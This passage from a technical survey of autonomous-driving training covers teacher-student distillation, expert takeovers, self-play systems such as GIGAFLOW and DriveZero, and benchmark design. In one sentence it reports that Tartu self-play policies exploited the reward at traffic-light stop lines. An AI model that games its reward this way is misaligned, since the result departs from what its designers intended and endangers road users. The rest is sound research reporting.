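OPTED reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 drives. Direct reinforcement learning with PPO took 6.2 million drives to reach the same score, about 900 times as many. In AlpaSim, 32 drives with VaVAM took 524 seconds on a machine with eight H100 processors. At that rate, 6,800 drives would take about 31 hours and 6.2 million more than three years.

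OPTED reduces only the number of drives the student needs. The total amount of trial and error does not fall, because the teacher needed 22 million drives of its own. However, OPTED moves the trial and error to a simulator where each drive takes few resources, and several students can share one teacher.

With enough drives, direct reinforcement learning did slightly better than OPTED. It scored 93.9 and drove 3.47 km between infractions, compared with 93.0 and 2.86 km for OPTED and 93.3 and 3.17 km for the teacher. Direct training can surpass the teacher because it optimises the reward itself, whereas distillation only brings the student closer to the teacher. However, OPTED's student was closer to human drivers in how abruptly its forward and sideways acceleration changed.

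A camera-based student is likely to fall further short of its teacher. In AlpaSim, the teacher scored 64.8 when it drove by following planned paths, as the students do, while the students scored 41.8 and 37.1. One reason is the form of the output. In PufferDrive, a student that planned paths reached 87.8 after OPTED, while the one that output steering and acceleration directly reached 93.0.

Da Col and colleagues also tried two teachers with a memory of past observations. These scored 97.4 and 97.7, the latter the highest of any teacher, but their students drove only 66% and 56% as far between infractions as the teachers did, compared with 90% for the student of the memoryless teacher. A teacher with memory bases its decisions on what happened earlier in the drive, but OPTED places it in a situation that the student reached, without that history. The student also acts on the current observation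 alone, so it could not reproduce decisions that depend on earlier ones.

### When the teacher has information the student lacks

A camera-based student faces a similar problem whenever the teacher reacts to something the camera can't see. Suppose a cyclist is hidden behind one in ten parked vans, and the teacher brakes at 4 m/s² only when the cyclist is there. The student gets conflicting targets for the same kind of image. If it minimises squared error, it learns the average, which is to brake weakly, at 0.4 m/s², for every van. If it minimises absolute error, as in OPTED, it learns the median, which is not to brake. More DAgger rounds would only add examples with the same conflict. A careful driver would slow down moderately for every van, but the teacher never demonstrates this because its input shows which vans have a cyclist behind them.

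Zhang and colleagues encountered this information gap with Roach. The coach's features include the planned route from its overhead view. The student's feature layers initially received only the image and speed, so they could not reproduce the route information, and training them to match the coach's features made the student worse. When the team added the navigation command to those inputs, the same training produced the best student.

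*LEAD* (CVPR 2026) addresses the gap by modifying the teacher, a rule-based CARLA expert called PDM-Lite, so that it drives only on information the student could have. The expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view, taking into account weather and time of day.

The student also lacks the simulator's exact speeds and distances. An expert with this data can pass another car with very little margin, but a student that copies the manoeuvre using estimates may crash. LEAD's expert therefore brakes for nearby visible hazards even when it doesn't predict a collision, and drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are.

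With the same student architecture and amount of data, these changes raised the student's driving score on Longest6 v2 from 22.5 to 34.1. The expert's score stayed at 73, so the student improved because the expert had become easier to imitate. On Bench2Drive's short routes, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

Better use of the route information, including three target points instead of one, raised the Longest6 score further, to 42.1. The student relied less on target points and collided less often, but it left its route more often because it no longer steered sharply back to the next point after going off course. The target-point bias had partly masked the student's inability to recover.

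With more data, more sensors and a larger network, the student reached 62 on Longest6, still 11 points below the expert. *LEAD* attributes most of the remaining gap to the compounding errors of behaviour cloning and suggests DAgger or reinforcement learning as a remedy. Zhong and colleagues combine DAgger with an expert whose field of view matches the student's.

The student still did much worse in a new town, so matching the teacher's information to the student's does not make up for roads missing from the training data. On CARLA's Town 13, with routes of about 12 km, the student scored 4.0 out of 100 on a distance-adjusted driving score without training data from that town and 14.7 with it. PDM-Lite scored 58.5.

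LEAD's changes required hand-tuning, and nobody has yet shown that they work for a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. Da Col and colleagues propose a similar idea for OPTED. If road users hidden from the student were also hidden from the teacher during training, the teacher could learn from collisions to slow down near parked vans. But a teacher without memory, such as OPTED's, would also lose track of a cyclist as soon as the cyclist passed behind a van.

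## Learning from expert takeovers (TakeVLA, RoG-DAgger)

OPTED's teacher only supplies training targets. An expert can also take control when the student gets into trouble, so the recording contains a real recovery from the student's own mistakes.

Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries because a competent driver seldom needs one. For example, SimLingo learned from PDM-Lite, the rule-based CARLA expert, which has far fewer near-collisions than SimLingo does. Zhong and colleagues measured this gap using time to collision, or how soon the car would hit another road user. Collisions caused about 80% of SimLingo's failed Bench2Drive routes, and nearly all of them were with another vehicle. This count excludes five routes on which an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, because SimLingo has no rear camera.

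### What a takeover reveals

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) showed how to learn from the timing of a takeover as well as from the driving that follows it. In its method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a person watches the learner drive and steps in only when its driving is no longer good enough. When the person doesn't step in, EIL treats the learner's actions as acceptable, even if the person would have chosen others. When the person does, EIL treats the learner's last few actions as bad and the person's actions as examples of how to recover.

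EIL turns this information into constraints on a learned cost $Q(s,a)$. Lower values are better here, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. The constraints are

$$\begin{aligned}Q(s,a)&\le B &&\text{while the expert does not intervene,}\\ Q(s,a)&>B &&\text{just before a takeover,}\\ Q(s,a_E)&<Q(s,a') &&\text{after it, for every other action } a',\end{aligned}$$

where $B$ is a fixed threshold and $a_E$ is the expert's action. Each violation adds its size to the loss. With $B=0$, if an action just before a takeover has a cost of −0.3, it adds 0.3, and training raises its cost.

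Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn a sharp corner. The car learned to do this reliably without a collision after 311 time steps of human control, while behaviour cloning still failed after 1,680. HG-DAgger, which learns only from the human's part of each drive, needed 223 steps, but its steering was 61% jerkier than EIL's, and the car weaved. Most of its training data was abrupt recoveries. Spencer and colleagues also proved that a method trained only on the human's part can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

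### TakeVLA and warnings before the takeover

TakeVLA, which Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, introduced, also uses the moments before a takeover. It starts from SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that writes a short driving decision with a reason and then plans a path. PDM-Lite monitors the model's drives in CARLA and takes over for 2.5 seconds if

- PDM-Lite would slow down behind another vehicle but the model has not responded for half a second,
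- a collision would follow within one second if everyone kept their speed and direction, or
- the car is stuck in dense traffic after missing its chances to change lanes.

The model learns to imitate PDM-Lite's driving and to produce a sentence that explains it. Software rewrites the sentence to be more urgent, based on what caused the takeover. For example, an instruction to slow down behind a vehicle becomes an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision.

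In the second before the takeover, the model is still driving, so there is no expert path to copy. TakeVLA attaches the warning to these moments and trains only the text:

$$L=L_{\text{text}}+(1-m)\,L_{\text{path}},$$

where $m$ is 1 before a takeover and 0 otherwise. This relies on the model's text influencing its path, so that an earlier warning leads to earlier braking. SimLingo's training includes exercises for this purpose, which TakeVLA continues.

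The last step is reinforcement learning in reconstructed takeover scenes. The model proposes eight outputs for a recorded moment, and a simple simulator without camera images follows each planned path for two seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The reward at each step is

$$r_\tau=-d_\tau-30\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}],$$

where $d_\tau$ is the distance from the expert's path. The simulator takes five steps a second, and the discount factor is 0.9. A path that stays 1 m away from the expert's throughout scores about −7. A path that matches the expert's but touches another vehicle after one second loses 17.7 for that step alone. GRPO then makes the better outputs more likely.

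Like Qwen-Drive's rewards, this reward scores a single plan. But many of the scenes start in situations caused by the model's own errors, so the model can practise choosing a way out of them.

### The gain from demonstrations and the gain from rewards

Gao and colleagues added the parts of TakeVLA one at a time in the first round of training. The table gives Bench2Drive results and the average time to collision with road users ahead.

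| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| + takeover driving | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| + more urgent text | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| + warnings before takeover | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| + reinforcement learning | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Takeover driving and its text labels account for 2.46 of the 3.00 points gained in driving score, and reinforcement learning for 0.54. Reinforcement learning also raised the success rate by about one route out of 220. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance, since SimLingo's driving score has a standard deviation of 0.95 points in the results that Zhong and colleagues list. However, reinforcement learning was applied last, after the demonstrations had already corrected many mistakes, so it might have helped more on its own.

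The warnings improved safety margins the most, adding 0.46 seconds to the time to collision. Reinforcement learning added 0.17 seconds, but only when the reward included the collision penalty. With a reward based only on the distance to the expert's path, reinforcement learning reduced the time to collision to 7.54 seconds.

Two more rounds of takeovers and training raised the driving score to 89.72 and the success rate to 73.73%. Each round repeats every step, so these later gains don't show how much the rewards contributed. Time to collision stopped improving after the first round. Gao and colleagues think this is probably because PDM-Lite reacts to things outside the model's camera view.

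Takeovers also reduced the inertia problem. SimLingo normally depends on a hand-written rule that pushes the car forward after a long stop. Without this rule, its success rate was 55.5%, while TakeVLA's was 68.2%.

### RoG-DAgger and simulated corrections

A warning to stop does not specify how hard to brake or where to steer, and two moments with the same warning may require very different paths. RoG-DAgger, which Zhong and colleagues also built on SimLingo, calculates a path and speed for each moment before a failure and uses no reinforcement learning.

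Zhong and colleagues first checked whether PDM-Lite's plans would have prevented SimLingo's crashes. They took 7,226 moments from the last second before a collision and simulated the car following PDM-Lite's plan from each one. The car still crashed in 45% of cases. PDM-Lite responds to most predicted collisions by braking on its planned route, without checking whether braking is enough to avoid the collision.

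RoG-DAgger makes this check with a rollout, a simulation of up to two seconds. The rollout moves the car using a simple vehicle model and the same controllers that drive it in CARLA, and holds other road users' steering and throttle at their current values. For collisions that did occur, the predicted time was off by 0.18 seconds on average.

When PDM-Lite calls for an emergency stop, RoG-DAgger proceeds as follows:

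1. It simulates full braking on the current path. If this avoids the collision, the student stays in control.
2. Otherwise, it shifts the path sideways in steps of 20 cm, up to 3 m, and rejects paths that stray too far from the lane. It combines each path with full braking. Inside a junction, where a stopped car may be in the way, it also tries half and a quarter of the current speed.
3. If one of these plans avoids all predicted collisions, the expert takes over and follows it. The takeover is immediate if the car would otherwise crash within one second. If the crash is 1 to 1.5 seconds away, the search must succeed in two of four consecutive frames.
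4. If no plan works and the crash is less than a second away, the expert takes over and brakes fully.

One of the paper's examples is a lane change into slow traffic. PDM-Lite moves the car towards the next lane, predicts a collision and brakes fully, but the car can't stop in time and hits the other vehicle. A student that copied this response would learn to crash while braking. RoG-DAgger's expert brakes too, but it also shifts the path away from the other vehicle. A moment later, a new rollout shows that the shift was too small, and the expert makes a larger one. The predicted time to collision rises from 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, and the car stops without contact.

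RoG-DAgger collects its data in two runs. In one, the student drives until it crashes or breaks a traffic rule, and then the expert takes over and recovers. The training targets are the expert's calculated plans for the two seconds before the failure and its actual driving during the recovery. In the other run, the expert takes over before the crash, and training uses only the expert's driving after the takeover. A single run would not work as well, because early takeovers would prevent many of the failures. As in *LEAD*, the expert ignores road users outside the student's view.

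### Results without reinforcement learning

Zhong and colleagues also built a baseline that used TakeVLA's takeover rules and PDM-Lite as the expert, but no rewards. The baseline started from the same student as RoG-DAgger. Fail2Drive tests driving policies on unfamiliar objects and scenario layouts.

| Method | Bench2Drive: score / success | Longest6 v2: score | Fail2Drive: success |
|---|---|---|---|
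| SimLingo | 85.1 / 67.3% | 22 | 55% |
| TakeVLA rules, no rewards | 87.6 / 67.4% | 36 | 58% |
| RoG-DAgger | 90.1 / 73.3% | 45 | 63% |
| TakeVLA | 89.7 / 73.7% | – | – |

RoG-DAgger matched TakeVLA on Bench2Drive without any rewards. The baseline scored 87.6, about two points less than TakeVLA. TakeVLA without rewards scored about the same as the baseline after its first round (87.25), so the two-point gap does not measure the value of reinforcement learning. Most of it probably comes from TakeVLA's two further rounds.

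The largest gain was on the long routes of Longest6 v2, where errors have more time to compound. The driving score there doubled from 22 to 45. Some of the gain over SimLingo may come from the backbone, because RoG-DAgger uses a newer language model than the original SimLingo. The improvement on Bench2Drive was just as large with the same backbone, but Zhong and colleagues do not report this check for the other two benchmarks. The backbone difference does not affect the comparison with the baseline. Both methods completed 83% of the distance on the long routes, so RoG-DAgger's nine-point lead comes from fewer or less serious infractions.

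On Fail2Drive, RoG-DAgger stopped for a fully blocked road in most tests, although its training routes did not include that scenario, while SimLingo often hit the blocking vehicle. Learning to brake before its own collisions evidently helped the student in some new conditions too. But when a wall blocked the road, RoG-DAgger succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 100% in the familiar version. It also did worse than SimLingo in a group of robustness tests, possibly because it had become too cautious near roadworks. TransFuser++, which uses lidar and has no takeover training, succeeded in 61% of the unfamiliar scenarios, so a model can reach this level without takeovers.

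### Takeover timing and the expert's competence

If the expert takes over too early, the student never reaches the dangerous situations it needs to learn about. The baseline with TakeVLA's rules collected 168,000 samples, over three times as many as RoG-DAgger, but produced a weaker policy. Giving the baseline RoG-DAgger's expert did not help.

Zhong and colleagues compared the rules by recording when each would have triggered a takeover in the same drives. In 276 drives that ended in a collision, TakeVLA's one-second collision rule first triggered within the last two seconds in 138 and earlier in 133. RoG-DAgger's rule triggered within the last two seconds in 180 and earlier in 40, but never triggered in the other 56. Many of those 56 collisions involved objects that the expert represents poorly, such as open car doors. In 699 drives without a collision, TakeVLA's rule triggered in 416 and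 RoG-DAgger's in 204.

Waiting too long to take over also does harm. When Zhong and colleagues delayed RoG-DAgger's takeovers by 0.3 seconds, collisions with the road user that had triggered the takeover rose from 11% to 28%. Taking over earlier than the default brought no clear benefit. Removing the run of early takeovers from the training data lowered the student's success rate on Bench2Drive by 7.7 percentage points. Cutting the full dataset to the same size lowered it by only 1.5 points, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

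The student's progress also depends on how well the expert drives. RoG-DAgger's expert scores 55 on the long routes, only ten points more than its student. PDM-Lite scores 73, but it uses information that the student lacks. An inconsistent expert can also stop the student from improving. In *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a simulated racing expert often judged similar-looking situations differently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but then stopped improving.

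### Takeovers on real roads

People who supervise real cars often take over late. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,031 takeovers in which a car with driver assistance was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A policy that copies these recordings may also learn to brake late. Drivers also take over when the car's plan is fine, and the recording does not show what would have happened if they had waited.

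*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) corrects for both problems using 11,162 takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities. The method shifts the human's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, so a swerve that began two seconds into the recorded path might begin half a second in. Some shifted paths leave the road, so a learned scorer compares them with the recorded path and with variations of the model's own plans. In the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate replaces the recorded path only if it scores clearly higher, which happened in about a third of cases.

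The original model succeeded in 70.9% of 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real takeovers. Training it to copy the human recordings raised this to 75.3%, and training it on the corrected targets raised it to 81.6%. Optimising the planner directly, with the same kind of scorer as the reward, reached only 77.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the planner then drifts towards paths the scorer has not learned to judge. The success criteria they list cover collisions and valid plans but not progress, so more cautious driving could account for some of the gain. Other traffic moves as it did in the recording, and they do not report a road test of the updated model.

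These takeovers came from cars already in use, so collecting them required little extra work. Training from scratch on a real vehicle is much harder on the supervisor. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes such an experiment, which combined reinforcement learning with human takeovers. The car behaved almost randomly for the first 10,000 steps, and the supervisor had to take over often. Takeovers became rarer until about step 50,000, when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles were added to the tests and the takeover rate rose sharply. By step 80,000, the car could complete its route without help.

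## Driving learned without human demonstrations (GIGAFLOW, DriveZero)

Takeover methods need an expert that can drive better than the student. Self-play trains a policy without an expert or demonstrations, though people still write the reward and supply the maps. A single policy controls many simulated cars at once and learns from all of them as they drive among each other. As the policy improves, the cars around each car also drive better.

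### GIGAFLOW's simulator and reward

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained such a policy at Apple in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Its roads come from 128 variants of eight CARLA maps, made by stretching, shearing and mirroring them. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to trucks. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination, sometimes via waypoints.

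The policy's inputs are the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of the 20 nearest road users. It does not receive images or information about where those road users are going. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses one of 12 combinations of changes to its forward and sideways acceleration.

The reward pays 1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination, and small amounts for moving along a lane. Penalties apply for collisions, leaving the road, running a red light, reversing and harsh acceleration. For a collision at speed $v$, in metres per second, the term is

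$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha+0.1\,|v|),$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3 that stays fixed for the whole drive. A crash at 10 m/s costs a car with $\alpha=3$ four points. A car with $\alpha=0$ loses only one point, which it can earn back at the next waypoint.

Most of the other weights vary in the same way, so some cars keep to their lane while others run red lights or even drive against the traffic. Each car receives its own weights as an input but not those of the others, so one policy learns a range of driving styles and how to cope with drivers whose style it can't observe. To make the traffic less predictable, up to 5% of cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy isn't trained on these faulty cars' experience, so it learns to avoid them without learning to drive like them.

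GIGAFLOW uses a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward one minute away keeps 82% of its value. This horizon is much longer than BC-SAC's, and it affects how the policy drives. In one test, the policy chose a different route because of an obstruction 156 m ahead.

A full GIGAFLOW training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight A100 processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues estimate the cost at less than $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the run. Training skips about 80% of the recorded steps, those whose advantage is close to zero, because the policy learns almost nothing from uneventful driving. This more than doubled the training speed.

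Difficult skills appeared late. In a test where several highway lanes narrow to one, cars trained for 100 million steps left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion steps, cars in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion they all merged reliably. Demonstrations let a policy skip much of this early trial and error, but that matters less when training can run for a trillion steps.

### Results on benchmarks outside its training

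Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. Waymax is a simulator that uses Waymo's public recordings. The last column gives the strongest earlier policy in each comparison. For CARLA, the GIGAFLOW team reran that policy themselves.

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 driving score | 92 | 83 |
| CARLA, LAV driving score | 99 | 92 |
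| nuPlan, reacting traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, drives with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |
| Waymax, drives that leave the road | 0.43% | 1.11% |

The CARLA scores are weak evidence of how well GIGAFLOW drives on new roads, because it trained on altered CARLA maps. They are also not comparable with the scores of camera-based policies, because GIGAFLOW and the rule-based experts it beat both receive exact positions. The other two benchmarks are more informative, because the policy had never driven on a real street layout and had to handle mislabelled traffic lights and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. Evidently, a planner with a good description of its surroundings could handle real roads despite their novelty.

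On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all 187 collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided five. In about 42% of them, the car already overlapped another road user when the scenario began.

In GIGAFLOW itself, the policy drove 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States. The two figures aren't comparable because every other car in the simulation ran the same policy with the same cautious settings, so the result shows only how well the policy drives among copies of itself.

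### TerraZero, OpenGigaflow and a weaker reproduction

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play system, built at Applied Intuition, that addresses some gaps in GIGAFLOW's simulated world. The system uses real street layouts from Waymo's data and nuPlan, along with five CARLA towns, and adds parked cars, crash sites, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians, which follow simple rules. Wu and colleagues trained their reported policies without the datasets' recorded traffic. They write that one of these policies is the first fully learned planner to lead both nuPlan's standard test set and InterPlan, a set of rare situations that require interaction with other road users.

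TerraZero simulates 2.8 million steps a second on eight processors. Wu and colleagues compare this with GIGAFLOW's 530,000 without skipping uninformative steps, but GIGAFLOW reaches 1.2 million when it skips them, possibly on older hardware. A self-play policy that the same company trained in TerraZero needed 96 hours on 16 A100 processors for 2.4 billion km. That is about 1,500 processor-hours, compared with 1,900 for GIGAFLOW.

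Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues at Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University released an open-source version of GIGAFLOW in late 2026. It trains only on CARLA maps and needs one graphics processor instead of the original's eight. They report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that it matches the benchmark performance of GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero. The reproduction is not fully independent, because Eugene Vinitsky worked on both GIGAFLOW and OpenGigaflow. But anyone can now check the result, which was impossible when only companies had successful versions.

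*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using ideas from GIGAFLOW. They usually turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions, but they performed worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. This reliance is a natural weakness of self-play, because a policy can learn to push in if every other car brakes for it.

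### From exact positions to camera images

These policies receive exact positions, so their skill must still pass to a policy that has only cameras. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, do this by replacing the policy's inputs and keeping its decision-making. The self-play policy condenses the road and the surrounding traffic into two lists of numbers, the features, from which its last layers choose an action. Xiong and colleagues freeze those layers and train a new network to produce suitable features from a camera image. The training data is 1.83 million nuPlan frames, each with an image and a description of the scene. For every frame, the frozen teacher supplies the target, and the student minimises

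$$L=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^T(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi^S(\cdot\mid I)\big)+0.5\,L_{\text{struct}}.$$

The first term matches the student's action probabilities for image $I$ to the teacher's for the scene description $o$. The second compares scenes in pairs. If the teacher's features for a queue at a red light and a broken-down lorry have a similarity of 0.9, and the student's have 0.4, the pair adds $0.5^2=0.25$ to this term before averaging. The student's features can therefore differ from the teacher's, as long as the similarities between scenes match. This stage takes ten hours on eight A100 processors.

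Xiong and colleagues tested the student on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark that renders reconstructed streets with Gaussian splatting. They report that it matched or exceeded earlier camera-based policies. They had to redefine two parts of the score because their policy chooses one action at a time, while the benchmark is designed for planned paths. These changes make small differences from other methods hard to interpret.

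The student never drives during this training and sees only images from positions that a human driver reached, so the policy-induced shift that self-play removed from the teacher can return in the student. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) avoids this by letting the student drive in a simplified renderer called Gigapixel while a GIGAFLOW-style teacher labels the situations it reaches, as in DAgger. The student then adapts to real images. It reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than self-play directly from images. This is further evidence that learning from a teacher is more efficient, as OPTED showed with students that started from human driving.

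### DriveZero's teacher

*DriveZero*, from the car maker Xiaomi, also combines a teacher without demonstrations and a camera-based student, but the reported teacher does not use self-play. DriveRL, as the teacher is called, controls one car in each of 196,608 parallel worlds, which start from recorded nuPlan scenes. In half of the worlds other vehicles replay their recorded movements, and in the other half they follow a car-following rule. The teacher starts with random weights and trains with PPO for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. Its reward is

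$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\Big).$$

Here $h_t$ is a penalty for a serious event such as a collision, which ends the drive and sets $d_t$ to 1. Reaching the goal earns the bonus $g_t$. The six scores $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, measure safety, rule compliance and comfort. Because the scores are multiplied together, a car with five perfect scores and one of 0.2 earns a fifth of the amount available at that step, so it can't make up for tailgating by steering smoothly.

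When driving, the teacher can also search before it acts. It samples up to 63 alternatives to its preferred action, simulates each for one second, and uses the critic to estimate the reward after that. It switches only if an alternative is clearly better. The nuPlan results below include a replay of the human log as a reference.

| nuPlan test | Human log | DriveRL | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
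| Standard, replayed traffic | 93.53 | 95.16 | 95.54 |
| Standard, reacting traffic | 80.32 | 94.25 | 94.53 |
| Hard, replayed traffic | 85.96 | 89.97 | 91.13 |
| Hard, reacting traffic | 68.80 | 89.18 | 89.15 |
| Random, replayed traffic | 94.03 | 94.50 | 95.93 |
| Random, reacting traffic | 75.86 | 95.00 | 95.12 |
| Mean | 83.08 | 93.01 | 93.57 |

The mean of 93.57, more than ten points above the human log, overstates the advantage over a human driver. The lead is 18 points in reacting traffic, where the other cars no longer move as they did when the log was recorded and the replayed human cannot respond to them as a real driver would. It shrinks to three points in replayed traffic, where the human's decisions still fit the situation. Even that lead is measured by nuPlan's formula, which the human driver was not trying to maximise.

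### DriveZero's camera-based student

For each recorded frame, the teacher drives for four seconds from the human's position, and the student learns to propose the teacher's path from four camera images. A separate part of the student learns to rank its 64 proposed paths by NAVSIM's scoring rules.

The most direct comparison of human and teacher demonstrations is an ablation with a small version of the student. It scored 93.92 on NAVSIM when trained on human paths and 93.61 when trained on the teacher's paths for the same scenes. The score rose to 94.41 only when the teacher also drove towards other goals, such as turning right where the human went straight on. The teacher's driving was thus no better an example than the human's, and its advantage is that it can also demonstrate routes nobody drove. The differences are small, though, and on NAVSIM the student never has to deal with the consequences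 of its own errors.

On HUGSIM, which does test this, the full-size student scored 39.4 out of 100, little more than Gigapixel's 38.5. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes from SimScale, many with the car away from the recorded path, raised the score to 46.6, the highest in Xiaomi's comparison. DrivoR, a planner that learned from human demonstrations and also used SimScale scenes, scored 38.1. The added scenes may have helped the student because they supplied images from positions a human driver would not reach, although more data of any kind might have helped. Even the best version completed only 54.5% of the average route.

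### What "without demonstrations" leaves in

None of these systems trains a policy to copy a human path, but they differ in how much other human data they use.

| System | Maps | Recorded traffic | Camera images | Pretrained vision models | Human paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW, OpenGigaflow | CARLA | No | No | No | No |
| TerraZero | Real and CARLA | No | No | No | No |
| TerraTransfer | Those of its simulator | Scene descriptions for the student | 1.83 million nuPlan frames | DINOv3 | Only as camera positions |
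| DriveZero | nuPlan | Starting scenes, and replay in half the worlds | nuPlan, plus SimScale | Four, including DINOv3 | Teacher's goals and camera positions |

DriveZero depends the most on human driving. During training, the teacher's goals are places the human driver reached later in the recording. These goals show where a sensible driver would be in a few seconds, but not how to get there. The vision network learned from web images and driving footage, including Waymo's. Some HUGSIM scenes also come from Waymo's data, so the student may have trained on images of similar streets, though it did not train on HUGSIM itself.

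GIGAFLOW is good evidence that a planner that receives exact positions can learn to avoid collisions and make progress in simulation without demonstrations. The camera-based systems support a narrower claim, because they can do without human paths as targets but still need images that somebody collected by driving.

### Human conventions

A reward for safety and progress often allows several good ways to drive. Suppose two cars approach a gap wide enough for only one. Either "the car nearer the gap goes first" or "the faster car goes first" works if both cars follow the same rule. Cars trained by self-play may settle on either rule and will then rarely collide with each other, but they may collide with a human driver who expects the other rule. Demonstrations show which rule people use.

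Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, therefore add a small amount of human driving data to self-play. Their method, human-regularised PPO, learns mainly from reward, but an imitation term biases the policy towards human behaviour. In post-training, by contrast, the policy usually learns mainly from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then refines it.

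Later work suggests that the amount of human data can be tiny. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 minutes of recorded driving, 0.04% of the Waymo training set it drew on, with roughly 60 years of self-play, about a million times as much. Adding the human data markedly improved the policy's coordination with stand-ins for human drivers. Without it, the policy could drive aggressively and thread through narrow gaps, whereas the policy trained with it waited for others to pass. If this holds with real people, demonstrations may be needed mainly to choose between conventions, which takes far less data than learning to drive.

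*SPACeR* (2025) uses human data on a larger scale. It uses a model trained on recorded traffic to reward the self-play policy for moves that a human would be likely to make. Realistic simulated traffic is useful because a policy that trains among implausible drivers may learn the wrong reactions. Wu and colleagues object that imitation terms tie a policy to the recorded behaviour and stop self-play from exploring beyond it. They report that TerraZero, which uses no demonstrations, produces traffic about as realistic as that of the best self-play method with a human reference model.

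### Whether benchmarks reward resemblance correctly

Part of this disagreement is about measurement, because some tests give too much weight to how closely a policy resembles human driving. On Waymax, GIGAFLOW's average distance from the human path was 5.87 m, compared with 2.26 m for a cloned policy that collided ten times as often. KE:SAI notes more generally that a recording shows one way to drive through a scene when others may be just as safe.

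The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures realism more carefully, by how probable the recorded behaviour is among many simulated versions of a scene. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human behaviour, 0.66 for the best imitation-based model in the comparison, and 0.50 for a policy that leaves everyone standing still. GIGAFLOW did well on collisions, but its choice of speed was much less human. It scored 0.26 on that component, while most of the leading imitation models scored above 0.42. An overall score can hide this difference, which may matter to a driver judging whether an approaching car will stop. On the collision component, 30% of pedestrians in the recordings are counted as colliding with something, presumably because of how the data represents them, and a simulation gets full marks only if it reproduces this.

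Other tests probably give too little weight to resemblance to human driving. On NAVSIM, DriveZero's best student scored 95.3 and the human driver 94.8. The human had perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and the student did not, but the student scored higher on progress, 92.5 to 87.5. Xiaomi shows scenes in which the human hesitates on a clear road and the student drives on. Some of that hesitation is surely wasted time, but some may be courtesy or caution that NAVSIM's formula does not count.

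nuPlan's reacting cars only follow a simple rule, so a policy loses little by being hard for people to predict. Xiaomi found that adding self-play to DriveRL's training hardly changed its nuPlan score, and attributes this to the simple traffic in the test. It nevertheless turns self-play on for the version it runs in real cars, because it expects human drivers to respond in ways that neither replayed nor rule-based traffic does.

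## Obstacles and situations absent from training (Fail2Drive)

Most CARLA scores for camera-based policies come from tests that reuse the kinds of scenario the policies trained on, with the same models of cars, cones and pedestrians. These tests cannot distinguish a general skill from a memorised cue. For example, CARLA's standard construction site has a warning sign and traffic cones. A policy that has learned to change lanes whenever it detects the sign would pass every construction site in the test, and so would one that has learned to steer around anything blocking its lane. The two would behave differently only at a site without the sign, which neither the training nor the test contains.

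*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) is a benchmark that includes obstacles and situations absent from training. It consists of 100 pairs of routes in Town 13, a 100 km² CARLA map with residential, industrial and rural areas. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic. One is familiar, and the other adds or changes a single element, for instance by replacing a crossing pedestrian with a zebra. The routes average 219 m, so a failure usually has one identifiable cause. Developers may use models pretrained on other data, but they may not train on the new scenarios or objects.

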